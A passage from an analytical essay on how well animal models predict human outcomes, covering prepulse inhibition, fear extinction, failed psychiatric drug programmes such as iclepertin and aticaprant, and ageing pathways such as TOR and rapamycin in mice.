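The animal results are just as unspecific. PPI falls in adult rats if researchers damage the hippocampus soon after birth, raise the animals alone, or cause seizures in their first days of life. In mice, deleting any one of many genes lowers it. As with compulsive grooming, so many different faults lower PPI that researchers can't identify the fault from a low score.

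### Finding old drugs and finding new ones

Drug companies hoped to use PPI to predict which compounds would help patients. Rats given a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors lose PPI, and antipsychotics prevent the loss. In experiments from the early 1990s, the potency of antipsychotics in this test correlated at 0.99 with their potency in patients. The test also correctly identified quetiapine, then a new compound, as an antipsychotic, and it is now widely used.

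A correlation of 0.99 is extraordinarily high for a behavioural test, but the method nearly guarantees a high correlation because researchers create the deficit by stimulating dopamine receptors, and antipsychotics block those receptors. A compound that treated schizophrenia in some other way could easily fail the test.

Researchers tried to get round this by reducing PPI with ketamine or phencyclidine instead. They hoped that only second-generation antipsychotics would reverse the effect, and that these drugs would be more effective and easier to tolerate. But chlorpromazine, the oldest antipsychotic, also reversed the effect of ketamine, and clozapine, a second-generation drug, did little or nothing against phencyclidine in several rat studies. In patients, the newer drugs showed no consistent advantage and had side effects of their own.

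Researchers who had spent decades on PPI concluded in the 2010s that their animal models met all three of Willner's criteria but had produced no breakthrough for patients. The test was very good at finding drugs like the existing ones, which reduce hallucinations and delusions but do little for memory, daily functioning or quality of life. Low PPI also isn't what patients complain about, so even a drug that restored it through exactly the right circuit might not help them, especially if schizophrenia results from brain wiring that went wrong before birth.

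Some of these researchers now propose using PPI to identify patients whose brains still work well enough to benefit from psychological treatment. In a 2012 study of patients with schizophrenia, those with higher PPI before cognitive behavioural therapy improved more, with a correlation of 0.69. Single small studies often produce correlations that large, and later studies often find smaller ones. For this use, PPI only has to predict who will benefit, so researchers can test it directly in patients and don't need a rat model with the same circuit.

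### Fear extinction

Fear extinction looks like a stronger case because the laboratory procedure closely resembles a treatment that already works. A rat hears a tone and then gets a mild shock to its feet. After a few repetitions, it freezes at the tone. The researcher then plays the tone many times without the shock, and the freezing fades. In the human version, a volunteer sees a coloured light followed by a mild shock to the wrist, and researchers measure sweating through the skin's electrical conductance.

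Extinction doesn't erase the original memory. In both species, the fear can return after a delay or when the tone or light appears in a different place. The animal seems to learn that the tone or light is safe here and now, and this new memory competes with the original one.

The main parts of the circuit are the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex. The association between the tone and the shock forms in the amygdala, which triggers freezing through its connections to the brainstem. During extinction, the infralimbic cortex, a small region of the rat's prefrontal cortex, becomes better at activating cells that inhibit the amygdala's output. Researchers have established this in rats by recording from, damaging and stimulating these regions. The human counterpart of the infralimbic cortex is probably the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down behind the forehead, but most of the evidence for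 this comes from brain scans, which show activity but not what it causes.

In exposure therapy, a standard treatment for anxiety disorders, patients face what they fear until they learn it is harmless. Anything that made extinction last longer in rats might therefore make the therapy work better. Researchers studying PPI never had a comparable treatment to build on.

### D-cycloserine from rats to patients

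In the early 1990s, researchers found that blocking NMDA receptors in a rat's amygdala prevented extinction. This suggested that a drug with the opposite effect might strengthen it. D-cycloserine, an old tuberculosis antibiotic, makes NMDA receptors somewhat more active. In 2002 Michael Davis's laboratory reported that rats given the drug before extinction training were less afraid of the conditioned stimulus the next day. Rats that got the drug without the training were as afraid as before, so the drug was helping them learn, not simply calming them.

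Two years later Kerry Ressler, Davis and colleagues tried it in 28 people with a fear of heights. Each had two sessions of therapy in a virtual glass lift and took a pill of either D-cycloserine or placebo before each one. Those who took the drug improved more, and were still ahead three months later. Few psychiatric treatments have come so directly from an animal experiment. According to *Dose Timing of D-Cycloserine to Augment Exposure Therapy for Social Anxiety Disorder*, the trial was the culmination of more than a decade of basic research and caused considerable excitement.

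The estimated benefit of D-cycloserine shrank as evidence accumulated. The first pooled analyses found small to moderate gains, but Rodrigues, Figueira and colleagues (2014), in *Does D-Cycloserine Enhance Exposure Therapy for Anxiety Disorders in Humans?*, still called the drug "a promising, but as yet unproven intervention". A later analysis, cited in *Effect of d-cycloserine on fear extinction training in adults*, found an advantage over placebo of 0.25 standard deviations in early response to treatment, with a larger effect in social anxiety than in other anxiety disorders.

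*D-cycloserine augmentation of behavior therapy for anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders* (Bürkner, Bittner and colleagues, 2017) pooled 23 studies with 1,314 patients and estimated a benefit of 0.12, with a plausible range from a benefit of 0.27 to a harm of 0.02. With an effect of 0.12, a typical patient on the drug does better than about 55% of patients on placebo, compared with 50% if the drug had no effect.

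*New Agents in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review, gives a similar account. A 2015 review by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, found no difference from placebo. The review also describes a trial of 169 people with social anxiety, in which the drug added no benefit to 12 sessions of group therapy, and two trials in panic disorder, with 24 and 33 patients, which also found no benefit.

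Small early trials tend to exaggerate effects, which is probably most of the explanation. Researchers have also suggested an explanation based on how the drug works. Recalling a memory can make it briefly changeable before the brain stores it again, a process called reconsolidation. Hofmann, Wu and Boettcher (2013), in *D-Cycloserine as an augmentation strategy for cognitive behavioral therapy of anxiety disorders*, point to evidence that D-cycloserine can strengthen reconsolidation too. If a patient ends a session still frightened, the drug might strengthen the fear instead of the new learning. The benefit from good sessions and the harm from bad ones would then cancel out in the average.

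If this idea is right, the drug should work best when patients take it only after a session that went well. *Dose Timing of D-Cycloserine* reports a trial that tested this in 152 adults with social anxiety. The drug helped when patients took it before every session or after every session, but not when they took it only after sessions that ended with low fear, the schedule the theory favoured.

Patients on the tailored schedule would have received fewer doses, so the result doesn't refute the theory. But it removes the most obvious way to defend the drug's effectiveness. It also leaves a conflict between a positive trial of 152 people and a negative trial of 169 people with the same disorder.

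The rat experiments may still be right, and D-cycloserine may well strengthen the same kind of learning in both species. The rats had acquired their fear in a box a few days earlier, and they needed only a better memory of the extinction session to lose it. A patient may have avoided parties for 20 years, and the treatment includes many sessions and a therapist's advice. If patients usually remember their sessions well enough, a drug that improves that memory would add little. A mechanism can therefore be the same in both species without being the step that limits patients' recovery.

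### Mismatch negativity

Mismatch negativity gives a closer match than PPI because the score is itself a brain signal. A person hears a run of identical tones with an occasional odd one, such as a higher or longer tone, while electrodes on the scalp record brain activity. The odd tone produces a negative shift in voltage after 50 to 200 milliseconds, according to Garcia and colleagues. People don't have to respond or even listen, and many watch a silent film during the test. Researchers can therefore play the same tones to a monkey or a rat and look for the same signal.

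Mismatch negativity also does better on the drug test. Ketamine reduces it in healthy people, and drugs that block the same receptor reduce it in monkeys.

The match with rodents is less certain. Neurons respond less to a sound they have just heard many times, so a rare tone gets a bigger response because it is rare. To separate this effect from the detection of a broken pattern, researchers also play the rare tone among many different tones, where it is just as rare but breaks no pattern. If the response is still larger in the original sequence, the brain has detected the broken pattern. Some rodent studies find this extra response, but the results depend on the type of change and where the electrodes are.

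Mismatch negativity is weaker in patients with schizophrenia, and Garcia and colleagues report that it is also weaker in unaffected relatives and in people at very high risk of psychosis. In the high-risk group, it seems to help predict who will develop psychosis. Prepulse inhibition has a poorer record in relatives. A drug that restored mismatch negativity in monkeys would have a reasonable chance of restoring it in patients too, but the weak signal may be only a marker of their illness, so restoring it might not treat the illness itself.

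## Psychiatric drugs designed from mechanisms that failed in human trials

If the same process causes symptoms in an animal and in a patient, a drug that corrects that process in the animal should also help the patient. Over the past two decades, companies have tested this prediction in psychiatry, sometimes in very large trials, and most of the drugs have failed.

It is often hard to work out why, because a drug of this kind helps patients only if all five of these conditions hold:

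1. The pathway matters in the animal, so changing it changes the animal's behaviour.
2. The pathway matters in patients too.
3. The drug reaches the pathway in the human brain, and alters it enough, at a dose people can tolerate.
4. Altering the pathway improves the symptoms of someone who is already ill.
5. The trial can detect the improvement.

If each of the five conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, the drug would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). A failed trial is no evidence against the animal model if the drug never reached its target or the trial couldn't have detected a benefit.

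Target engagement is evidence that a drug reached and altered the molecule or circuit it was designed to act on. The most direct way to measure it is a positron emission tomography (PET) scan with a radioactive tracer that binds to the same receptor as the drug. The more receptors the drug occupies, the less tracer binds. Without this evidence, researchers can't tell whether a drug failed because the hypothesis behind it was wrong or because the dose was too small.

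### Blocking mGluR5 in fragile X syndrome

Fragile X syndrome is the most common single-gene cause of inherited intellectual disability. It should have been the easiest case for designing a drug from a mechanism, because researchers can delete the same gene in mice to reproduce the patients' original genetic fault.

The gene's protein controls the production of other proteins that synapses need. Without it, a glutamate receptor called mGluR5 becomes too active and connections between neurons weaken too easily. According to the review *Fragile X Syndrome*, drugs that block mGluR5 reversed abnormal social behaviour in mice without the gene. *Fragile X targeted pharmacotherapy* attributes most of the field's clinical trials since 2008 to such results.

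Novartis tested one of these drugs, mavoglurant, in two 12-week trials, with 175 adults and 139 adolescents. Behaviour improved no more on the drug than on placebo, and the company ended its programme in 2014. *Mavoglurant in Fragile X Syndrome* reports on 148 adults and 119 adolescents who took the drug for up to 34 months. Their behaviour gradually improved, by more than in the placebo groups of the original trials. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the patients and their families knew they were getting the drug and nobody took a placebo for the same length of time.

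*Molecular Biomarkers in Fragile X Syndrome* reports that the later trials of mavoglurant found no benefit in patients whose gene was completely silenced or in those whose gene was partly silenced. This counts against the explanation that the trials failed because they included the wrong patients. An earlier study of 30 males had supported that explanation, because seven whose gene was completely silenced improved on the drug, while 18 whose gene was partly silenced did not. The difference made sense because the seven were the most like the mouse, which makes none of the protein.

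Another possible explanation is that treatment came too late, after the brain had developed for years without the protein. The FXLEARN trial, published in 2024, tested this by giving mavoglurant or placebo to 99 children aged three to six, along with six months of language training. Both groups made progress, but the children on the drug did no better than those on placebo. This counts against the explanation, though treatment may still have started too late, since much of brain development happens before the age of three.

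The drug may still have had an effect. *Effects of mavoglurant on visual attention and pupil reactivity* reports on 57 patients from the Novartis trials who looked at photographs of faces while a camera tracked their eyes. Those on mavoglurant looked at the eyes in the photographs more than those on placebo did, and their pupils reacted more. This change is relevant because people with fragile X tend to avoid eye contact. But it is a secondary finding from a small group divided among three doses and a placebo, and it could easily be chance.

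The mouse model has the same genetic cause as the human illness, and the receptor may well play the same role in both. The drug's failure in human trials shows that sharing the original cause isn't enough for a model to predict what will treat the illness. There are many steps between a missing protein and a person's behaviour, and blocking one receptor may correct more of them in a mouse than in a person.

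### Raising glycine in schizophrenia

Researchers can't model schizophrenia by deleting a single gene, so they have relied heavily on ketamine and other NMDA blockers, which impair thinking in healthy people. If patients' NMDA receptors are underactive, making them more active might help. The receptor needs both glycine and glutamate to open, and a transporter called GlyT1 clears glycine away. Blocking GlyT1 should leave more glycine for the receptor.

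Roche's bitopertin was the first such drug to reach large trials. It improved rodents' performance on tasks that depend on the prefrontal cortex, and in a phase 2 trial (a mid-sized test for signs of benefit) it modestly improved patients' motivation and social withdrawal. It then failed in phase 3, the large trials meant to confirm a benefit. The dose may have been part of the problem. *Rational and Translational Implications of D-Amino Acids for Treatment-Resistant Schizophrenia* describes an "inverted U", in which the benefit disappeared at high doses, perhaps because neurons withdraw their NMDA receptors when glycine is too high.

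Boehringer Ingelheim then developed iclepertin to treat the cognitive problems of schizophrenia, for which there is still no approved drug. Rosenbrock, Desch and Wunderlich (2023) set out the company's case in *Development of the novel GlyT1 inhibitor, iclepertin (BI 425809)*. Iclepertin restored working memory in mice given an NMDA blocker, and it helped rats recognise another rat they had met 24 hours earlier. It raised glycine in the spinal fluid of rats and healthy men, with larger increases at higher doses. In a phase 2 trial of 509 patients, two of the doses improved cognition.

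The phase 3 result was clearly negative. *Efficacy and safety of iclepertin for cognitive impairment associated with schizophrenia* (Keefe, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports three trials in which 1,835 patients took either iclepertin or placebo for 26 weeks. Scores on a set of cognitive tests rose by 2.29 points with iclepertin and 2.17 with placebo, according to *Iclepertin Found Ineffective in Treating Cognitive Impairment Associated With Schizophrenia* (Psychiatric Times, 2025). The difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 points in favour of placebo to 0.65 in favour of the drug. One standard deviation among healthy people is 10 points on this scale, so even the top of that range is less than 0.07 standard deviations.

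Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Emerging non-D2 receptor-based therapies for schizophrenia* that practice effects made a benefit harder to detect, because patients improved by taking the tests repeatedly. But practice raises scores in both groups. It would hide a real benefit only if it left patients with little room to improve, and a gain of two points is not evidence of that.

Before the phase 3 results came in, a smaller phase 2 trial of iclepertin combined with computerised cognitive training had already missed its goals (*Efficacy and safety of iclepertin (BI 425809) with adjunctive computerized cognitive training*). *GlyT1 (SLC6A9) inhibition in neurological and psychiatric disorders* still calls iclepertin a therapeutic candidate for cognitive impairment in schizophrenia, which is hard to reconcile with the phase 3 data.

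Since iclepertin raised glycine in people as it did in rats, the drug probably reached its target. The dose probably wasn't the problem either, because the 10 mg used in phase 3 had seemed to work in phase 2. However, glycine levels in the spinal fluid may not match those at the synapses that matter. Wang and colleagues cite a proposal that blocking the transporter on astrocytes, the brain's support cells, could deplete the glycine that those synapses need when they are active. A third drug, luvadaxistat, was meant to strengthen the same receptor by preserving a different molecule, D-serine. It also failed to repeat its promising early results, and its development ended in September 2024.

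The animal experiments had a similar weakness to the prepulse inhibition tests. Researchers blocked the mice's NMDA receptors and then showed that iclepertin, a drug designed to strengthen those receptors, helped. This is good evidence that iclepertin counteracts an NMDA blocker, but it doesn't show that patients think poorly for the same reason as the mice. The rats in the recognition test were healthy and had only forgotten another rat after a day.

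### Pomaglumetad and the question of dose

Blocking NMDA receptors also makes some neurons release too much glutamate. Eli Lilly's pomaglumetad stimulates two other receptors, mGlu2 and mGlu3, that reduce this release. In rodents, drugs of this type suppressed both the glutamate surge and the hyperactivity that NMDA blockers cause.

In the first trial in patients, pomaglumetad and olanzapine, an established antipsychotic, both beat placebo over four weeks. In the second, neither did, because patients on placebo improved by an unusually large 14.6 points on the standard symptom scale. Since even olanzapine failed, the second trial is weak evidence about whether pomaglumetad works.

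*A double-blind, placebo-controlled comparator study of LY2140023 monohydrate in patients with schizophrenia* (Downing, Kinon and colleagues, 2014) describes a third trial designed to avoid this problem. Independent raters who didn't know the study design scored the symptoms, mostly by video. All patients first took a placebo for a week, and the main analysis excluded those who improved markedly that week. The researchers then assigned 1,013 patients to six weeks on one of four treatments.

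| Treatment | Average change in symptom score |
|---|---|
| Placebo | −7.9 |
| Pomaglumetad, 40 mg twice a day | −9.4 |
| Pomaglumetad, 80 mg twice a day | −7.1 |
| Risperidone, an established antipsychotic | −16.6 |

Neither dose of pomaglumetad differed significantly from placebo. The trial could detect an effective antipsychotic, because risperidone clearly worked even though only about half the patients finished the study. Another trial of pomaglumetad ended early when an interim analysis suggested it would fail.

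Downing and colleagues also planned a separate analysis that excluded white patients with one version of a serotonin receptor gene, because genetic results from earlier trials had suggested that these patients responded less well. Among the remaining patients, the lower dose beat placebo by 3.3 points, which fell well short of the strict threshold the researchers had set for a subgroup result.

The doses might still have been too low. In *Proof of mechanism and target engagement of glutamatergic drugs*, Kantrowitz, Grinband and colleagues (2020) gave 95 healthy volunteers either a placebo or pomaglumetad, at 80 or 320 mg a day, for ten days. The higher dose was twice the highest dose in the 1,013-person trial. The volunteers then received ketamine in a brain scanner. Ketamine normally increases activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, and a drug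 that reduced glutamate release should weaken this response.

Neither dose significantly weakened it, but the higher dose reduced the psychosis-like symptoms that ketamine caused. Kantrowitz and colleagues conclude that an even higher dose may be needed. But if the drug relieved the symptoms without reaching its target, it is hard to explain how it worked. The scan may be a poor measure of whether the drug reached its target, or the effect on symptoms, which was only just statistically significant, may have been chance. Patients in the large trial also did no better on 80 mg than on 40 mg, which is slight evidence against underdosing.

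The same study also tested a second drug of this type, TS-134. The low dose reduced the brain response by about 31% from its earlier level, although the difference from placebo wasn't statistically significant. Tripling the dose removed the effect, so doses of these drugs could be too high as well as too low.

Pomaglumetad doesn't treat acute schizophrenia at the tested doses. It is much less clear whether the glutamate theory is wrong, because nobody has shown that the drug suppressed a glutamate surge in patients, or that these patients had one. Wang and colleagues report that pomaglumetad is back in development, with biomarkers used to choose the patients.

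### Kappa-opioid blockers and the reward circuit

The kappa-opioid receptor responds to dynorphin, a natural opioid involved in stress and negative emotion. Much of the animal evidence comes from addiction research. *Novel medications for problematic alcohol use* reports that, in animals, long exposure to alcohol makes the receptor more active and weakens dopamine signalling in the reward circuit. Blocking the receptor prevents stress from triggering a relapse. A blocker might therefore help people with anhedonia, the inability to enjoy things, which is a core symptom of depression.

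NIMH tested the idea in Fast-Fail, a programme it launched in 2012. Researchers would use small trials to check whether a drug reached its target and changed the relevant circuit before anyone paid for large trials. Magaraggia, Di Cesare and colleagues describe the programme's test of the kappa blocker aticaprant in *Application of the research domain criteria in early-phase clinical development*. PET scans showed that aticaprant occupied nearly all the receptors at a dose people could tolerate. Researchers then gave the drug or placebo for eight weeks to 89 people with anhedonia and a mood or anxiety disorder.

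The main outcome was activity in the ventral striatum, measured in a brain scanner while patients anticipated winning money. This activity increased more with aticaprant than with placebo, so the drug had altered the circuit as planned. Scores on an anhedonia questionnaire also improved, but *Pharmacological Monotherapy for Depressive Disorders* notes that the drug did no better than placebo on depression or anxiety. A later phase 2 trial in patients with depression found a benefit of 0.36 standard deviations.

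In March 2025, Johnson & Johnson (2025) stopped the phase 3 aticaprant programme because of "insufficient efficacy in the target patient population". Results from one of the stopped trials appeared in November 2026, in a registry record summarised in The Priority Review's *Aticaprant had -8.1 versus -9.6 MADRS change in terminated Janssen Phase 3* (2026). After six weeks, depression scores had fallen by 8.1 points with aticaprant and 9.6 with placebo. Only 68 patients had scores at six weeks, so the data are compatible with anything from the drug being nearly 3 points better than placebo to it being nearly 6 points worse.

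Neumora's rival drug, navacaprant, did no better. In a phase 3 trial with 383 adults, depression scores improved by 12.5 points in both groups (Psychiatric Times, 2025). Neumora argued that this might be an anomaly and cited aticaprant's phase 2 results as evidence that the mechanism worked. Fierce Biotech's *J&J fails to ace Ventura, stopping phase 3 depression program* noted that aticaprant's later failure made this argument harder to make. In June 2026, Neumora announced that two more phase 3 trials had missed their main goal and that it was giving up on the drug (Neumora, 2026).

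Magaraggia and colleagues attribute aticaprant's failure partly to the design of phase 3. The early trial selected people with anhedonia across several diagnoses and measured their response to reward, whereas the later trials recruited people with major depression and used a general depression scale. The criticism of the scale is reasonable, but the criticism of patient selection is weaker because the phase 3 trials did require moderate to severe anhedonia. In the trial with published results, anhedonia improved by 9.8 points with the drug and 8.7 with placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. A stronger criticism is that no trial selected patients whose striatum responded weakly to reward, who might have been the ones to benefit.

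The simplest reading is that aticaprant reached its receptor and altered the reward circuit, but that this did little for depression. The striatal response may be a marker of anhedonia rather than a mediator. *Emerging Medications for Treatment-Resistant Depression* reports that ezogabine, a drug that acts on potassium channels, improved anhedonia without a statistically significant change in the same brain response.

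Blocking the receptor may well strengthen reward signalling, as the animal experiments suggested, since the human scans are consistent with this. If there was a mistake, it was inferring that stronger reward signalling would relieve depression, which experiments on alcohol-dependent animals couldn't have tested.

### Orexin blockers and xanomeline-trospium

Some drugs designed from mechanisms have worked. In 1999, researchers traced inherited narcolepsy in Dobermans and Labradors to a faulty receptor for orexin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Another team found that mice unable to make orexin also fell asleep abruptly. Soon afterwards, researchers found that people with narcolepsy had lost most of the cells that make orexin.

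If losing orexin makes people sleepy, blocking it for a night should help people with insomnia, and it does. In 2014, suvorexant became the first orexin blocker approved in the United States, and two more have followed.

The dogs were a model of narcolepsy, but the inference to insomnia required only that orexin keeps healthy dogs, mice and people awake. This is much easier to establish than that the animals share a cause of illness with people who sleep badly. An orexin blocker can help even if the insomnia doesn't come from too much orexin, just as a drug that slows the heart can help a person who doesn't have too much adrenaline. Sleep is also far easier than depression to measure in the same way in animals and people.

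Xanomeline-trospium had a harder target. Xanomeline stimulates muscarinic receptors, which respond to the chemical messenger acetylcholine. In rodents, activating two of these receptors (M1 and M4) has effects like those of an antipsychotic. A 1990s trial of xanomeline for Alzheimer's disease found that it reduced hallucinations and delusions in patients.

The drug then stalled because it caused nausea and other gut problems at useful doses. Developers solved this by combining it with trospium, which blocks the same receptors in the body but doesn't enter the brain. In two phase 3 trials, the combination beat placebo by 9.6 and 8.4 points on the schizophrenia symptom scale, and American regulators approved it in September 2024. Without trospium, a good mechanism would have looked like a failure because patients couldn't tolerate the dose.

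Xanomeline succeeded with a mechanism that is only partly new. Stimulating M4 reduces dopamine activity in a pathway linked to psychosis, so the drug may act on the same target as older antipsychotics by a different route. This could help explain why it added no significant benefit in a trial of patients already taking antipsychotics (Wang et al.), though the other drugs may simply have left less room for improvement.

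Emraclidine was meant to be a more precise version, strengthening acetylcholine's effect on the M4 receptor alone. A similar compound had looked promising in mice. In November 2024, AbbVie announced that emraclidine had failed in two phase 2 trials. In each trial, patients on the better dose improved by only 2 to 3 points more than those on placebo, who improved by 13.5 points in one trial and 16.1 in the other.

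Wang and colleagues suggest that the best results may require stimulating M1 as well as M4, which would explain the difference between the two drugs. But emraclidine's trials didn't include an established antipsychotic for comparison, so a strong placebo response is still a possible explanation. If M1 does matter, the mouse experiments identified the right receptor family but were misleading about which receptor to target.

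### Lucky early trials, placebo response and the choice of patients

Bitopertin, iclepertin, pomaglumetad and aticaprant all had at least one encouraging trial in patients before they failed. Chance alone would produce some of this pattern, because companies take a drug further only if its early results look good. If 10 of every 100 new drugs work, and phase 2 trials pass 80% of those and 10% of the rest, then 8 drugs that work and 9 that don't would enter phase 3. More than half would fail there even if the phase 3 trials were perfect. False positives are even more likely when trials have several doses and outcomes, because researchers can pick the best result.

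Trial failures are often attributed to a high placebo response. This explanation is convincing for pomaglumetad's second trial because olanzapine, an established antipsychotic, also failed in it. It is much less convincing when a trial includes no established drug for comparison, because patients who improve a great deal on placebo may still improve more on an effective drug. Placebo response can't explain the failure in the 1,013-patient trial, in which risperidone clearly outperformed placebo.

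The idea that the drug would work in the right patients is harder to dismiss, because researchers can always propose another subgroup. It is plausible for schizophrenia and depression, where one diagnosis may cover several illnesses. But it did poorly when researchers tested subgroups defined by gene silencing in fragile X and by the serotonin receptor gene in schizophrenia. Better diagnosis may also help less than hoped, since the fragile X patients already shared a known genetic cause.

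Iclepertin provides the strongest evidence that the mechanism was wrong, or at least too weak to matter, because the drug raised glycine in people and the trials were large enough to rule out a worthwhile average benefit. The evidence against kappa blockers is nearly as strong, with four disappointing programmes or trials across two drugs. It is still unclear whether pomaglumetad was tested at the right dose, more than a decade after its largest trial. A scan like the one that showed aticaprant filling its receptors might have settled this before 1,013 people enrolled.

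## Ageing pathways conserved from yeast to mammals

Researchers who design psychiatric drugs usually can't be sure that a mouse and a patient share the relevant mechanism. Ageing researchers have more reason to expect shared mechanisms, because mice and people have versions of many of the genes that affect lifespan in yeast and worms, inherited from an ancestor that lived over a billion years ago. Biologists call a chain of molecular interactions a conserved pathway if different species have inherited it from a common ancestor and it still works in much the same way in each.

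Lifespan is also far easier to compare across species than depression is. If common descent can justify extrapolating from a laboratory species to people, it should do so for ageing.

### The insulin/IGF-1 pathway

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* normally dies within three weeks. In 1988, David Friedman and Thomas Johnson reported that worms with a mutation in the gene *age-1* lived an average of 25 days at 25 °C, compared with 15 days for normal worms. Five years later, Cynthia Kenyon's laboratory found that mutations in a second gene, *daf-2*, more than doubled lifespan. The mutants stayed active and fertile. Kenyon (2011) recalls in *The first long-lived mutants* that biologists had not thought ageing was under active control.

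Both genes belong to the insulin/IGF-1 pathway, named after insulin and a related hormone, insulin-like growth factor 1. *The Intersection of Aging, Longevity Pathways, and Learning and Memory* and *Mitochondrial deficiency* describe how it works in the worm:

1. Insulin-like hormones, which signal that food is plentiful, activate a receptor on the cell's surface. The gene *daf-2* codes for this receptor.
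2. The receptor activates an enzyme, which *age-1* codes for. The enzyme makes a signalling molecule that activates further enzymes.
3. Those enzymes attach phosphate to a protein called DAF-16, which keeps it out of the cell's nucleus.
4. If the signal weakens, DAF-16 enters the nucleus and, with two other proteins, switches on genes that help protect the cell.

*daf-2* mutants lose their extra lifespan if they also lack a working *daf-16* gene, so DAF-16 mediates the effect. Few psychiatric endophenotypes have passed such a direct test of mediation.

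A young worm in harsh conditions can enter a tough alternative stage called the dauer. *DAF-16/FoxO in Caenorhabditis elegans and Its Role in Metabolic Remodeling* explains that geneticists first studied *daf-2* because mutants became dauers even when conditions were good. The *daf-2* pathway didn't evolve to make worms live longer. Mammals have several versions of DAF-16, called FOXO proteins.

### The TOR pathway

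TOR is an enzyme that helps cells match their growth to their food supply. In mammals it works as part of two protein complexes, and the one that matters most for ageing, mTORC1, responds to amino acids and hormones. According to *Bench to bedside* (Lamming, 2026), mTORC1 has two main effects when nutrients are plentiful: it drives cells to make proteins and grow, and it suppresses autophagy, the process by which cells break down and recycle their own parts. When mTORC1 is less active, cells make less protein and recycle more.

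Reducing TOR activity lengthens life in yeast, worms, flies and mice. *Tor1/Sch9-Regulated Carbon Source Substitution Is as Effective as Calorie Restriction* cites an experiment in which turning down the worm's TOR gene from the first day of adulthood more than doubled lifespan. Lower protein production is probably part of the reason, since mice that lack S6K1, an enzyme through which mTORC1 promotes protein production, also live longer.

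The drug rapamycin, which doctors use to stop patients from rejecting transplanted organs, blocks mTORC1. It binds to a small protein in the cell, and the pair then attaches to TOR. (TOR stands for "target of rapamycin".)

### Comparing yeast and worm genes

Genes in different species are orthologous if they descend from a single gene in the species' last common ancestor. Biologists usually infer this from sequences. They find the yeast protein most similar to a given worm protein, then search the worm's proteins for the closest match to that yeast protein. If the closest match is the original worm protein, they treat the two genes as orthologs.

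Orthologous genes can affect lifespan differently in different species. Genes sometimes duplicate, and the copies may divide the original function between them or compensate for each other's loss. Worms have a single insulin-type receptor, whereas people have separate receptors for insulin and IGF-1. A person whose cells respond too weakly to insulin develops diabetes. A gene can also have the same function in two species but limit lifespan in only one.

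*The new biology of ageing* notes that biologists also had good theoretical reason to expect different species to age by different mechanisms. Natural selection has little effect on what happens after an animal has finished reproducing, and many wild animals are eaten before they grow old.

In *Quantitative evidence for conserved longevity pathways between divergent eukaryotic species*, Smith, Tsuchiya and colleagues tested whether genes that affect lifespan in worms also affect it in yeast. They listed 276 worm genes that lengthen life when their activity is reduced or altered, and looked for their orthologs in yeast. They could delete 76 of the yeast orthologs without killing the cell. For each deletion, they measured replicative lifespan, the number of daughter cells a mother cell produces before it stops dividing.

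Deleting the gene lengthened life in 11 of the 76 cases, or about 14%. The comparison group was 146 yeast genes that also had worm orthologs but had not been chosen for a link to ageing. Deleting these lengthened life in only 5 cases, or 3.4%. At that rate, two or three of the 76 deletions would be expected to lengthen life.

A difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000. Some worm genes had two yeast orthologs, and so two chances of a match, but the result remained significant after Smith and colleagues corrected for this. The size of the advantage, roughly fourfold, is much less certain because the comparison group contained only five long-lived strains.

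The inference is weak for any single gene. Of the 76 yeast orthologs of worm longevity genes, 65 did not measurably lengthen life when deleted. Smith and colleagues think they missed some real effects, since 15 more deletions lengthened life in one of yeast's two mating types but not in the other. Even if all 15 effects were real, about two-thirds of the deletions would still have had no measurable effect.

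Seven of the 11 shared genes help cells make proteins, and one of the others is a yeast gene for TOR. Smith and colleagues suggest that evolution preserved these genes because every organism has to adjust its growth and reproduction to the food available, and that longer life is a side effect. If so, other influences on ageing may differ much more between species.

Later comparisons give less evidence that these pathways are conserved in mammals. *Sis2 regulates yeast replicative lifespan in a dose-dependent manner* lists 12 pairs of genes that lengthen life in both yeast and worms when their activity is reduced, and none of them is known to do so in mammals. Few such genes are known in mammals, though, because mouse lifespan experiments take years.

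*The core genetic drivers of chronological aging in yeast are universal regulators of longevity* instead measured how long yeast cells survive without dividing. Yeast genes whose loss shortened survival were unusually likely to have orthologs linked to ageing in animals, but genes whose loss lengthened it were not. The pattern held for worms and flies separately but not for mice. Breaking a basic part of the cell probably shortens life in any species, so a shared gene whose loss shortens life is weak evidence of a shared way to lengthen it.

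### Rapamycin in mice

The results in worms, yeast and flies led David Sharp, a researcher in Texas, to propose testing rapamycin in mice, according to *Effect of rapamycin on aging and age-related diseases*. The US Interventions Testing Program, in which three laboratories run the same lifespan experiment on genetically varied mice, carried out the test. In 2009 it reported that rapamycin increased median lifespan by about 13% in females and 9% in males, although the mice were already 20 months old when they started taking it.

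A later experiment in the programme started at nine months and compared three doses. Lamming gives the increases in median lifespan:

| Rapamycin in food (parts per million) | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | 3% (not significant) | 16% |
| 14 | 13% | 21% |
| 42 | 23% | 26% |

At least twelve other research groups have tested rapamycin's effect on mouse lifespan, and most found an increase. Few findings in animal research have this much support. Two studies of genetically diverse female mice in *Analysis of lifespan across diversity outbred mouse studies identifies multiple longevity-associated loci* are among the exceptions. Rapamycin lowered the death rate by about a quarter in both, but didn't raise median lifespan. The paper suggests that treatment started too late, at 16 months, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the mice in the 2009 experiment started treatment even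 later.

Rapamycin's relationship to calorie restriction also changes between species. Many kinds of animals live longer if they eat less while still getting enough nutrients, and the yeast and worm experiments suggested that this works by reducing TOR activity. In flies, however, the benefits of eating less and of blocking TOR partly add together. In mice, the two treatments produce very different molecular changes, and mice on restricted diets have higher mTORC1 activity after meals in some tissues than mice that eat freely. Each treatment lengthens life in all these species, but the causal chain linking them in yeast may not be the main one in mice.

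### Sirtuins and resveratrol

In 2008, Smith and colleagues listed three groups of proteins that seemed to affect lifespan in several species: insulin-type receptors, TOR and the sirtuins. The evidence for sirtuins has since become much weaker.

In 1999, Leonard Guarente's laboratory found that an extra copy of the gene *SIR2* lengthened replicative lifespan in yeast by about 30%. Worms and flies with extra sirtuin also seemed to live longer. In 2003, David Sinclair and colleagues reported that resveratrol, a compound found in red wine, activated the human sirtuin SIRT1 in a test tube and made yeast live up to 70% longer. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline paid $720 million in 2008 for Sirtris, which was developing drugs to activate sirtuins.

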